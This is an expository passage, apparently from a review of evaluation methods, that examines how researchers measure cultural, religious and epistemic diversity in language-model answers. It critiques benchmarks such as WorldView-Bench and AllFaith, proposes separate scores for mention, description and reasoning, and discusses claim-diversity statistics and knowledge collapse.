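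A model may also have memorised published tests. Psychologists have used some of these tasks for decades, and a model's training text may include both the questions and the finding that East Asians answer them more holistically. The model could then reproduce that finding when it receives a familiar item in Chinese. Researchers can check for this by writing new items with the same structure and comparing the results. Sun and Wang used new items and found little effect, as memorisation would predict, but they also used newer models and a different procedure. The cleanest comparison would be to give old and new items to the same version of a model.

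The contrast between analytic Westerners and holistic Easterners is also uncertain. The University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* reports on research that found no clear division between the two groups. Even where national averages differ, many individuals from different countries can score alike, much as country explained only a minority of people's agreement with models in the European survey. So a model with a relational share of 0.42 doesn't necessarily think like an American, even if the American average is also 0.42. The model might choose relationships for tools and categories for animals, while Americans do the reverse. Comparing the answers triad by triad would reveal this mismatch.

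## Coding open answers for perspectives present and absent

Barkin's test of *malu*, the Indonesian word for shame, suggests that a model can know about a perspective and still leave it out of its advice. Coding open answers looks for such gaps on a larger scale, in four steps:

1. Collect questions that people might really ask and that name no perspective. "How can I forgive my brother?" qualifies, while "What does Islam teach about forgiveness?" does not.
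2. Let the model answer in its own words, without options or an instruction to be balanced.
3. Label the perspectives in each answer, using a list that the researcher wrote beforehand.
4. Compare the share of answers that contain each perspective with a baseline.

A multiple-choice test can't show which perspectives a model would leave out, because the options supply them. Suppose the question is who could help a parent whose child has died, and the options are a friend, a therapist, a member of the clergy, or all of these. A model could pick "all of these" every time and still never mention clergy to a grieving parent who asks for help. If the researcher forgets to list clergy, no model can choose that option, so its absence from the answers reflects only the researcher's oversight. Mundada, Surana and colleagues note in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*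 that most tests of whether models offer several viewpoints still use multiple-choice or question-answering tasks.

Open answers are hard to code because each one leaves out nearly everything that someone could have said. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) uses "omissive bias" to mean a model's systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective. Judging relevance requires a standard, so the fourth step matters as much as the labelling. Whether an omission is ever correct depends on the baseline.

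### WorldView-Bench

For *WorldView-Bench* (2026), Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write 175 open questions, 25 on each of seven subjects: ethics, religion, lifestyle, cultural norms, traditions, history and technology. One question is whether science and religion can coexist. Another language model checked the questions against written criteria, and two human experts made the final decisions. Eight models answered the questions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fanar, a model from Qatar.

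GPT-4o then picked out the cultural references in each answer, both explicit and implied, and sorted them into eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and Others. If Rᵢ is the number of references in class i, the share of that class is

Pᵢ = Rᵢ / Σⱼ Rⱼ,

and the score S is the normalised entropy of the eight shares.

The eight models averaged 0.13. Excluding the "Others" category, Western references dominated, even in Fanar's answers. With a system prompt to draw on many traditions and ways of knowing, the average rose to 0.26, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.56.

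Normalised entropy measures how evenly references are spread across the classes, so the first figure does not mean that the models were 13 percent culturally inclusive, as Mushtaq and colleagues read it. A model that divided its references evenly between two of the eight classes would cover a quarter of the classes but score ln 2 / ln 8 ≈ 0.33. If a model used only two classes, a 92 to 8 split would score 0.13 and a 77 to 23 split would score 0.26, so the doubled score could come from a fairly modest shift.

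The Others class is also a problem because it holds both smaller cultures and references that aren't cultural. A model that discussed machine consciousness only in terms of neuroscience could have all its references in Others and score 0. A model that cited only Western philosophers could also score 0. Readers need to see each class's share of the references to tell the two models apart.

The result also depends on whether the researcher calculates entropy for each answer separately or for all answers pooled. If eight answers each draw on a different class, the average entropy per answer is 0, while the entropy of the pooled references is 1. The average describes the range of classes a user sees in a single answer, and the pooled value describes the range across all users' answers.

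#### Agents that supply the categories

Mushtaq and colleagues got the highest score, 0.94, with a different setup. They gave each of several copies of GPT-4o, called agents, a cultural role. A coordinating agent divided up each question, the cultural agents wrote their contributions, and a final agent merged them into one answer. The comparison with 0.13 is uneven, partly because 0.13 is an average over eight models and 0.94 comes from GPT-4o alone.

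More importantly, the roles matched the classes that the score counts. The Islamic agent's instructions were to refer to the Quran, the Hadith (reports of Muhammad's words and deeds) and scholars like Al-Ghazali in ethical and historical discussions. The same three appear in the benchmark's description of its Islamic class. An agent that follows its instructions will therefore produce references the labelling model can easily recognise as Islamic.

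The number itself fits this explanation. Seven equal shares and an empty eighth class would give

S = ln 7 / ln 8 ≈ 0.94.

Each of the seven would then have a share of about 14 percent, the share Mushtaq and colleagues report. They also suggest that the roles left little room for references classed as Others. Asking for one contribution from each named culture and adding them up would give a similar score.

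The method therefore counts groups again. In the invented example of the ten healers, a model could earn full marks by assigning a single belief to each region, and agents with cultural roles can do the same. The agents' answer may still be useful to someone who wants a survey of traditions, but the score can't show whether the Islamic contribution resembles what Muslims think, or whether the merged answer makes any use of it.

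The theory behind the benchmark would support a better test, in which coders label each passage by its source of knowledge, whoever the speaker is. Mushtaq and colleagues take the theory from the sociologist Recep Senturk, whose idea of multiplexity contrasts a view that privileges empirical, secular knowledge with one that also accepts sources such as intuition and revelation. Senturk's distinction is between epistemic frameworks, but the benchmark's eight classes are civilisations, regions and religions. As a result, a Senegalese Muslim scholar belongs in two classes, and an African economist who argues only from statistics could count as African.

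#### Categories from people's own writing

Researchers can avoid choosing the categories themselves by deriving them from what people write. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) does this with book reviews. For each book, software split 1,000 human reviews into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings into clusters, which the researchers call aspects. They define a review's perspective as how its sentences are distributed across these aspects. They then placed models' reviews and 500 further human reviews in the same clusters.

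Some models and prompts came close to covering the range of perspectives in the human reviews, but the rarer ones remained underrepresented. Majer and colleagues also note that a single diversity score makes it hard to see which perspectives are missing. WorldView-Bench has the same weakness when someone reports only its entropy.

Clusters are also limited to what the sampled people wrote, and reviewers on an English-language website won't supply every view of a book. Software that groups sentences by similarity may put "I forgave him because God forgave me" with "I forgave him because I was tired of being angry", although the reasons differ.

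### The AllFaith benchmark

Wingate and colleagues tested whether models' open answers leave out one broad perspective, religion. They belong to CEFE-AI, a consortium of researchers from four American religious universities: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. Their AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark contains 150 questions that don't mention religion, on topics such as grief, marriage, honesty and purpose.

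Each of 27 models answered every question once, without a system prompt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0, for no religious content, to 4, for a predominantly religious answer. The researchers converted every score above 0 to 1, so naming a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader was enough for full credit. The mean was 0.084, which means about one answer in twelve had any religious content.

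Most models had a rate close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20's was noticeably higher. Small differences between the others mean little, because the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way for a model that mentions religion in 8 percent of 150 answers.

For the baseline, Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each person rated ten questions from a pool of 343 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes"). The average rating was about 3 ("Maybe"). Across the 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and how often models mentioned religion was 0.257, so expectations account for less than 7 percent of the variation (0.257² ≈ 0.066).

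The low rate of mention is hard to dismiss, because the standard for counting a mention was so low. The size of the gap between models and people is much less certain.

#### Selection of the questions

The researchers kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people and models, which makes the gap larger than in the full pool. Suppose people expect religion in half of the answers to each of ten questions, while models mention it in none of their answers to five of the questions and in 40 percent of their answers to the other five. Over all ten questions the gap is 50 − 20 = 30 points, but over the five with the greatest mismatch it is 50 points.

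Chance adds to the effect. Each question had about 33 ratings, so if half of all Americans expect religion in an answer, the share in a sample that size will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Choosing the largest mismatches therefore favours questions whose raters happened to be more religious. A fair estimate would come from all 343 questions, or from new ratings of the 150.

An earlier step, the selection of questions, affects the correlation. Most of the questions came from a public collection of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations, from which software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions. Two language models, Qwen and GPT-5, narrowed these to about 1,100 after they were told to keep only questions for which religion "likely SHOULD be part of" a strong answer. The researchers chose 205 of them by hand and added 138 from religious contributors.

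Religion was therefore a plausible topic for nearly every question in the pool, and people's average ratings varied little between categories. When one of two variables hardly varies, their correlation tends to be low. The correlation would probably have been higher if the pool had included questions about tax forms and bicycle repair, where neither people nor models bring up religion. The figure of 0.257 shows that models don't match people's expectations closely within this set of questions. It doesn't show whether models can distinguish these questions from ones where religion is irrelevant.

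GPT-5 helped select questions on the grounds that an answer without religion would be incomplete, and it was also one of the 27 models, most of which rarely mentioned religion in their answers. This resembles the gap Barkin found for *malu*, although GPT-5 was following detailed instructions about relevance when selecting the questions.

#### What the survey measured

The survey's instructions described "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might arise in a conversation between two ordinary people. The survey didn't cover answers from an AI system. Someone may expect a neighbour to mention church after a funeral but not want a chatbot to do so. Someone else may want the chatbot to mention it because the neighbours won't. Calling some of the questions religious may also have raised the ratings.

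The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* adds that the survey measured what people expect to hear, which may differ from the best answer, and that all the respondents were American. Respondents who were more religious expected more religion in the answers, so a survey in Sweden or Nigeria would probably have produced a different gap. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales aren't strictly comparable, because one measures expectations and the other measures behaviour.

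The border between religious and secular content was also unclear. The paper's scoring description gives meditation as an example of a religious practice, but its introduction contrasts meditation, which models do suggest, with prayer, which they don't. In one published example, a user who had made many mistakes asked what to do, and GPT-5.4 suggested talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The answer received a 0, although a spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader. The average score was only 0.084, so scoring a few such answers in every hundred differently would change it noticeably.

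#### Conflicting accounts of grief

The paper contradicts itself about which topics lead models to mention religion. Its abstract and discussion state that models do so more readily on abstract questions, such as the meaning of life, than on practical ones, and the discussion lists grief among the lowest-scoring topics. The results section puts grief among the higher-scoring topics and meaning and purpose among the lower ones.

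Figures in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) support the results section.

| Topic | People expecting religion | Answers mentioning religion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% | 43 points |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

Axios reports that the rate of mention ranged from 5 to 16 percent across topics, with grief the highest. The discussion also uses different topic names from the final benchmark. It may describe an earlier set of categories or the full pool of 343 questions, so both accounts could be correct for different questions.

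The published figures therefore don't establish that models treat religion as philosophy and avoid it in practical matters. The ranking of topics is also fragile, because the benchmark has only ten questions on grief, and a single question on which every model mentioned religion would add ten percentage points to the grief average. The gap between people and models varies less across topics than the rates of mention do, because people also expected religion most often on grief and least often on ethics.

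### Mentioning, describing and reasoning

An answer can mention a perspective without using it. In presentation slides about the benchmark, CEFE-AI (2026) shows a model's answer to a question about the essence of happiness. The answer received a score of 5.0, with the explanation that it included a reference to Buddhism. It names Buddhism, alongside Stoicism, as a tradition that values the peace that remains when craving subsides. But its practical advice is to cultivate close relationships, do worthwhile work, seek out moments of awe and practise gratitude, all of which someone who had never heard of Buddhism could have taken from a book on positive psychology.

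Wingate and colleagues deliberately chose the low bar and state that they measured representation rather than theological quality. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, David Wingate left quality to a second phase of the work. He also said the team had expected answers that gave the usual advice and then added a sentence offering to explore religious perspectives. Such an offer could be helpful, but a developer could raise the benchmark score from 0.084 to 1 just by adding that sentence to every answer.

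Three properties need separate scores:

- **Mention:** the answer names the perspective.
- **Description:** the answer gives an accurate account of it.
- **Reasoning:** the advice depends on something that the perspective holds to be true.

An answer can reason from a perspective without naming it, so the codes don't form a scale on which each level requires the one before. This is probably normal for a model's default perspective. For example, few answers that treat forgiveness as a form of stress relief explicitly identify that perspective. Counting mentions is therefore likely to miss the dominant perspective and pick up others that are named but contribute little to the reasoning.

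#### A scoring scale

Coders can give each perspective in an answer three scores.

| Score | Mention | Description | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not named | Missing or wrong | No advice depends on it |
| 1 | Named | True, but general enough to fit many perspectives | A minor piece of advice depends on it |
| 2 | (not used) | Accurate and specific | The main advice depends on it |

To score reasoning, the coder picks a belief that belongs to the perspective and supposes it is false. The advice depends on that belief if it would then lose its justification. If its justification would not change, the score is 0, no matter how often the answer names the perspective.

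This differs from the 0-to-4 scale that Gemini applied for Wingate and colleagues. That scale measures how much of an answer is religious, so a long, respectful summary of five religions could score 4 even if the advice at the end drew on none of them.

#### An answer about forgiveness

Suppose a user writes that their brother took money from their mother's account and has since told the user that he is sorry. The user asks how to forgive him. A model replies:

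> Forgiveness is something you do for yourself. Resentment keeps your body under stress, and letting go of it can help you sleep and think clearly. Judaism, Islam and Buddhism all value forgiveness. In Judaism, someone who has wronged another person must seek that person's pardon as well as God's. You could try writing your brother a letter that you never send, and forgive him when you feel ready.

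| Perspective | Mention | Description | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic (forgiveness relieves the person who was hurt) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Judaism | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Islam | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Buddhism | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer doesn't mention the therapeutic perspective, but everything the model recommends depends on it. There would be little reason to write a letter and never send it, for example, unless letting go of resentment helped the person who was hurt.

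Judaism gets a full score for description because the sentence about seeking pardon is accurate and specific, but the model then doesn't use it. Someone who reasoned from that sentence would give different advice. They would notice that the brother took the money from the mother but apologised to the user. They would ask whether he has repaid her and sought her pardon, and might add that the user can't forgive him on her behalf. Islam and Buddhism get 1 for description because "value forgiveness" is true of both but would also be true of many other traditions.

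This answer earns full credit under the AllFaith rule. Entropy calculated from mentions would also make it look more balanced than it is. The answer names Judaism twice, Islam once, Buddhism once and the therapeutic perspective never, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and normalised entropy over the four is 0.75. If the researcher instead calculates the shares from the reasoning scores, the therapeutic perspective has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0.

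#### Problems for the coders

Advice often has more than one possible source. Suppose another model writes, "Ask whether he has paid your mother back. The money was hers, so that pardon isn't yours to give." This fits the Jewish teaching, but a secular lawyer could say it too. A coder would be guessing if they credited Judaism, but would miss a possible source if they credited nobody.

To reduce this problem, researchers should choose scenarios on which perspectives give different advice, since advice they all share can't show which one the model used. If the brother has never apologised, therapeutic advice would usually be to let go of the anger for the user's own sake. Many Christians would also recommend forgiving him, but their reason would be that God forgives people who don't deserve it. A common Jewish position is that nobody has a duty to forgive someone who hasn't asked for forgiveness.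 In this scenario, the Jewish position differs from the other two in its advice, and if the model recommends forgiving him, its reasons may show which of those two it used.

Coders also need to know the perspectives they score. Someone who knows little about Islam can record that an answer mentions it but can't tell a specific description from a plausible invention. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives less familiar to the judge. It also warns that a system can appear more pluralistic just by producing more views, including unsupported ones. An LLM judge may also share the tested model's assumptions, and could therefore classify therapeutic advice as having no perspective.

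People who hold a view can judge whether an answer represents it. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 1,208 Americans judge eight models' answers to 60 questions. They grouped the participants by viewpoint and measured the share of viewpoints whose holders felt that an answer represented them adequately. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every viewpoint was represented. Feeling represented by an answer is different from finding that its advice uses one's reasons, so a researcher would need to ask about the two separately.

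Agreement between coders is likely to be highest for mention and lowest for reasoning, and researchers should report κ for each. A single combined score would hide both this difference and what changed after an update. For example, if a model's rate of mentioning religion rises from 8 to 60 percent while its rate of reasoning from religion stays at 2 percent, its developer has mostly taught it to add a sentence that mentions religion.

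## Measuring the range of claims and explanations a model offers

Coding an open answer shows which perspectives it uses. Researchers can also collect many answers and measure the range they cover together. Kirsten and colleagues give the example of students who each ask a model to write about a famous physicist. If every student gets an essay about Einstein, each essay can be accurate, but the class learns about only one physicist. Researchers can detect this narrowness by comparing a model's answers with a list of valid answers or by counting the different claims in its text.

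### Coverage of a list of valid answers

Kirsten and colleagues define epistemic coverage as the portion of all valid answers that a model provides. If A is the set of valid answers and A′ is the set of answers the model gave,

coverage = |A ∩ A′| / |A|,

where A ∩ A′ contains the answers that are in both sets and the bars mean "the number of". They call coverage narrow when |A ∩ A′| is below a threshold τ. They don't fix a value for τ, because a teacher may want many answers where someone else needs only one.

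To apply the definition, a researcher has to know why a question has several valid answers and whether anyone could list them all. Together, these two criteria give four types of question.

| Type of question | Example | Why several answers are valid | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear, limited answers | Which continent is the most diverse? | "Diverse" could refer to languages, species or something else | Items on a list |
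| Unclear, unlimited answers | Why do people lie? | The question could be psychological, social or philosophical | Kinds of answer |
| Clear, limited answers | List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025 | The question asks for a whole set | Items on a list |
| Clear, unlimited answers | Write a poem about AI | There is no end to possible poems | Kinds of answer |

When a question has unlimited possible answers, the researcher has to group them into kinds, such as themes or proof strategies, and the result depends on the grouping.

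Kirsten and colleagues tested two of the four types on ten models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 and five small models with 8 billion weights or fewer. To test unclear questions with limited answers, they asked for a well-known person in one of six professions. Some prompts asked only for a name, and others for a short article, biography, poem, quotation or story. Each model answered each of the 36 prompts 100 times. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify the person in each reply, then compared the names with Wikipedia's lists.

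| Profession | People on the list | Named by all models together | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |

The percentages depend heavily on the length of the list. The models named more composers than women philosophers but covered a far smaller share of the composers, because Wikipedia lists almost 5,000 of them. Most of those composers are not well known, and the prompts asked for well-known people, so a model that followed its instructions could not have come close to full coverage.

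Other results show narrowness without relying on list length. Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking for all 100 of its articles about a physicist. No model mentioned John Williams or Hans Zimmer, two of the best-known living composers. In ten replies to the same prompt, the models averaged between 1.9 and 4 distinct valid names. Raising the temperature mostly changed the writing. Gemini 3's two example stories about a chemist, written at different temperatures, had different titles and styles but were both about Antoine Lavoisier.

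To test a clear question with unlimited answers, the researchers used nine mathematical problems and had GPT-5 sort the proofs by strategy. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models repeatedly used Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs. Euclid's proof multiplies the primes on any finite list and adds 1, which gives a number with a prime factor that is not on the list. For Fermat's little theorem, the two Gemini models consistently used induction, while the GPT models tended to derive it from Euler's theorem. The model a student chooses could therefore determine which method of reasoning the student learns.

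#### What a model offers and what probing recovers

A model that always answers "Einstein" when asked to name a physicist may be able to name hundreds of others. Kirsten and colleagues therefore distinguish accessible diversity, the range users get from ordinary requests, from latent diversity, the range a researcher can recover by deliberate probing. To measure latent diversity, they repeated each request 100 times in new conversations, each time adding a list of the people the model had already named and telling it to choose someone else.

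| Model | Distinct names in ten ordinary replies | Distinct names after 100 rounds of probing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.9 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.5 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.8 | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.0 | 26 |

Gemini 3 offered the fewest names by default but could recover the most. Qwen 2.5, a small model, did the opposite. A low default score can therefore mean that a model leaves out information it could provide, which better prompts or a different interface might fix. It can also mean that the model has little information to provide, which neither change can fix.

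Users can get more variety without the researchers' exclusion lists by repeatedly asking "Can you suggest a different person?" in one conversation. This produced 8.2 distinct valid names on average. With ten replies for each prompt, ordinary requests produced 2.9 and probing produced 7.8.

Probing doesn't always reveal a model's full range. When GPT-4o wrote stories about a poet, 100 ordinary requests produced 21 valid names, but 100 rounds of probing produced only one. Perhaps the model started inventing poets once the prompt ruled out real ones. The reported ratio of accessible to latent diversity can therefore be high simply because the probing failed. It was 21 for GPT-4o's poets and often around 0.03 for Gemini 3.

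### Splitting answers into claims

Nobody could list every valid claim about democracy, so the coverage method doesn't work for most explanations. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, count the claims that a model actually makes when people ask about the same topic in many ways. Their method has four steps:

1. **Generate.** They put each topic into 200 request templates, such as a request for an essay, and collected the replies.
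2. **Split.** Llama 3.1 70B read each reply three sentences at a time and listed the separate claims about the topic.
3. **Cluster.** A small language model judged whether pairs of claims entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. Claims that did went into the same cluster.
4. **Score.** They calculated the diversity of the clusters from the share of claims in each.

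Many earlier studies grouped texts by similarity instead. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |u| is the length of u. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

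Similar texts can make opposite claims. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not. Neither statement entails the other, so a test of mutual entailment classifies them as different claims.

But mutual entailment is strict. "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" entails "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but not vice versa, so they count as different claims. A model can therefore raise its score by adding details to some of its replies. The clustering also misses some matches, which makes the text look more diverse than it is. An LLM judge classified about 14 percent of the unclustered claims it checked as belonging in a cluster.

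#### The effective number of claims

The score is called Hill-Shannon diversity. It is the exponential of entropy,

D = exp(H),

where the clusters of claims are the categories. Ecologists use it to measure the diversity of species. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and Extrapolation with Hill Numbers*, explain that it gives an effective number: how many equally common species would produce the same score. In the earlier example of a failed harvest, four causes with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 had an entropy of about 0.94, so D ≈ 2.56. They are about as diverse as 2.6 equally common causes.

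Effective numbers are easier to compare than entropies. Suppose a second model makes four completely different claims with the same shares. Combining equal amounts of text from the two models doubles the effective number to 5.1 but raises entropy only from 0.94 to 1.63.

#### Comparing samples of equal completeness

A larger sample usually contains more rare claims, so the score depends on how much text the researcher collects. Collecting the same amount from every model doesn't solve this. Suppose one model draws at random from 50 equally common claims and another from 500. A sample of 100 claims from each would contain, on average, about 43 different claims from the narrower model and 91 from the broader one. The broader model would look about twice as diverse, although its real range is ten times as large.

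The samples differ in completeness. The 43 claims cover 87 percent of the narrower model's range, while the 91 cover only 18 percent of the broader model's. If the researcher cuts the narrower model's sample to ten claims, its completeness also falls to 18 percent. It then contains about nine different claims, compared with 91 in the broader model's sample, which gives the true ratio of roughly ten to one.

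With a real model, the full range of claims is unknown, so the researcher has to estimate completeness from the sample. Ecologists call this completeness sample coverage, which here is the probability that the next claim belongs to a cluster already in the sample. This differs from Kirsten and colleagues' coverage, which compares a model's answers with a list of valid ones. A model that always makes the same claim has a sample coverage of 1 even if there are a thousand other valid claims.

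The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good realised that claims seen only once indicate how much is still missing. Wright and colleagues use a refined version of their estimate:

V = 1 − (f₁ / n) × [(n − 1) f₁ / ((n − 1) f₁ + 2f₂)],

where n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of clusters with one claim and f₂ is the number with two. With 100 claims, 20 seen once and 10 seen twice,

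V = 1 − 0.2 × [1,980 / (1,980 + 20)] = 1 − 0.2 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80.

The next claim therefore has about a 20 percent chance of being new. For each topic, Wright and colleagues found the model with the lowest sample coverage and randomly removed claims from the other models until their coverage matched.

### Diversity over time and across sources

Wright and colleagues applied the method to 27 models released between November 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics included general subjects such as human rights, as well as people and events from 12 countries. The models wrote 1.7 million replies, which contained 70 million claims.

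Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's effective number of claims was more than five times that of GPT-4o. Some of this rise could come from more detailed writing, since added details can create new clusters, but a fivefold increase would require a great deal of extra detail.

Every model was less diverse than a web search. For each topic, the researchers took Google's first 40 results and processed them in the same way as the models' responses. The search pages averaged 3,110 effective claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the pages usually had lower sample coverage than the models did, even after trimming. Both numbers describe what a large group of users could find. A single user sees much less, since few people read 40 pages or send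 200 requests about one topic.

Models made more diverse claims with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in search results and adds them to the prompt. RAG added about 657 effective claims to an average of 940. The researchers varied the order of the retrieved paragraphs between prompts, so a product that always retrieves the same passages might gain less. The gain was larger for countries whose search results were more diverse (r = 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most.

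Larger models produced less diverse claims. Without retrieval, a medium-sized model had 910 effective claims, while small models had about 219 more and large ones about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same familiar claims. The names that Gemini 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave fit this pattern, because the more capable model's answers included less of its knowledge.

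The researchers also tested whether the models repeat English or local-language accounts of a topic. For eight countries, they matched claims the models made without retrieval to the Wikipedia articles on each topic in English and in a local language, then measured the diversity of the matched claims. The claims matched to English articles were statistically significantly more diverse in five countries, and those matched to local-language articles were in none. All the requests were in English, so the result shows what an English speaker would learn. Asking about a Brazilian historical event in Portuguese, for example, might bring out more of the local account. Longer English articles, which offer more claims to match, may also have widened the gap, as may the greater difficulty of matching claims across languages.

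### Why another measure finds sameness

The rise in diversity seems to conflict with *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that models gave very similar answers. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations, 50 times each, and averaged the cosine similarity between a model's replies to the same request. For the 25 models they report in detail, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of model-request pairs. Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

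For reference, Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired replies, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. They note that this gives only a sense of the scale. A reply about time and a reply about phone cases will differ however repetitive the model is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs of replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same request.

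The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a chart of metaphors about time, in which the replies form two visible groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them and a weaver in 13.6 percent. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all replies, including those that offered several metaphors, and 1.86 among replies that gave just one. The figures don't show whether models are less original than human writers, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. *Artificial Hivemind* did not measure how varied people's replies are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced replies, but left it out of their comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

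The choice of measure explains much of the apparent conflict. When Wright and colleagues calculated cosine similarity for the model replies in their own study, most of the rise over time disappeared, and so did the effects of retrieval and model size. Only GPT-5 and the first Gemma models still stood out. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found an average similarity of 0.805 among mostly newer models, about the same as Jiang and colleagues had reported.

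For example, suppose an older model writes 50 essays about the Berlin Wall and uses the same ten facts in each, while a newer model draws ten facts for each essay from a pool of 100. The effective number of claims rises from 10 to nearly 100. But the essays still share a subject and may share an encyclopaedic tone, so their embeddings can remain close together.

The tasks also differ. Jiang and colleagues repeated each request exactly, while Wright and colleagues asked about each topic in 200 ways, which gives a model more reasons to vary its content. Many of Jiang and colleagues' requests also called for a single creative idea, and a model can know more facts without choosing from a wider range of ideas. Kirsten and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. In ten ordinary replies, Gemini 3 named an average of 1.9 different people, compared with 3.5 for Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 named 2.2 and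 GPT-4o named 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance, yet the number of claims in Wright and colleagues' test rose fivefold between versions of the same two models. A newer model may therefore be able to make many more claims about Einstein but still name him in nearly every reply.

### Knowledge collapse

Researchers worry about narrow answers partly because of their possible long-term effects. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and worth looking for. An archive may still hold a forgotten idea, but that makes little difference if no one thinks the idea is worth retrieving.

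Peterson simulated the process, treating knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can pay to learn something from the whole distribution, or pay less for an AI source that leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre. Public knowledge consists of the latest 100 things people have learned. When the AI source was 20 percent cheaper, public knowledge ended up 2.3 times as far from the true distribution as when both cost the same.

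The simulation assumes that AI cuts off the tails, so it can't show that real models do. The harm was minimal when the AI source left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the centre. It was also smaller when people quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become more valuable. Knowledge kept narrowing over time only when each new generation treated existing public knowledge as the full range.

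Wright and colleagues' results suggest that models are leaving out less than they used to, which makes knowledge collapse less likely. But people could still get a narrower range of information if they replace web searches with models whose answers are still less diverse than search results. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes another route to collapse that doesn't depend on narrow answers. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what their community knows, and they stop making that contribution when AI advice replaces their effort.

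Retrieval protects diversity only while its sources remain diverse. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-generated text fills the web. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's responses lose variety when the retrieved documents are its own writing. Filtering out AI-generated text would not fully solve this, because human-written text can still repeat a model's selections. For example, a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and write an article about its list.

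### What the scores leave out

Wright and colleagues' score doesn't measure whether claims are true. A model that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1987 in one reply, 1988 in another and 1989 in a third has made three different claims, so it scores higher than a model that correctly answers 1989 every time. A rise in diversity could therefore include a rise in errors, and researchers should check a sample of the claims in each cluster, especially the rare ones.

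Kirsten and colleagues count only valid answers, which is necessary because Qwen 2.5 offered Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher. However, their Wikipedia lists favour people whom Wikipedia's editors have noticed. When a model named someone who was not on the list, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the person as well known or not, with instructions to answer "no" if it didn't recognise the name. A real physicist who is famous in Harare but whom GPT-4o didn't recognise would count as invalid, just like an invented one.

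A reference list can also hide an omission if it leaves out the same things as the model. Peterson had two small models list twenty languages 100 times each. The models mentioned Italian 508 times and sign languages once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian. A reference list of only spoken languages would have made the models' coverage look better than it was.

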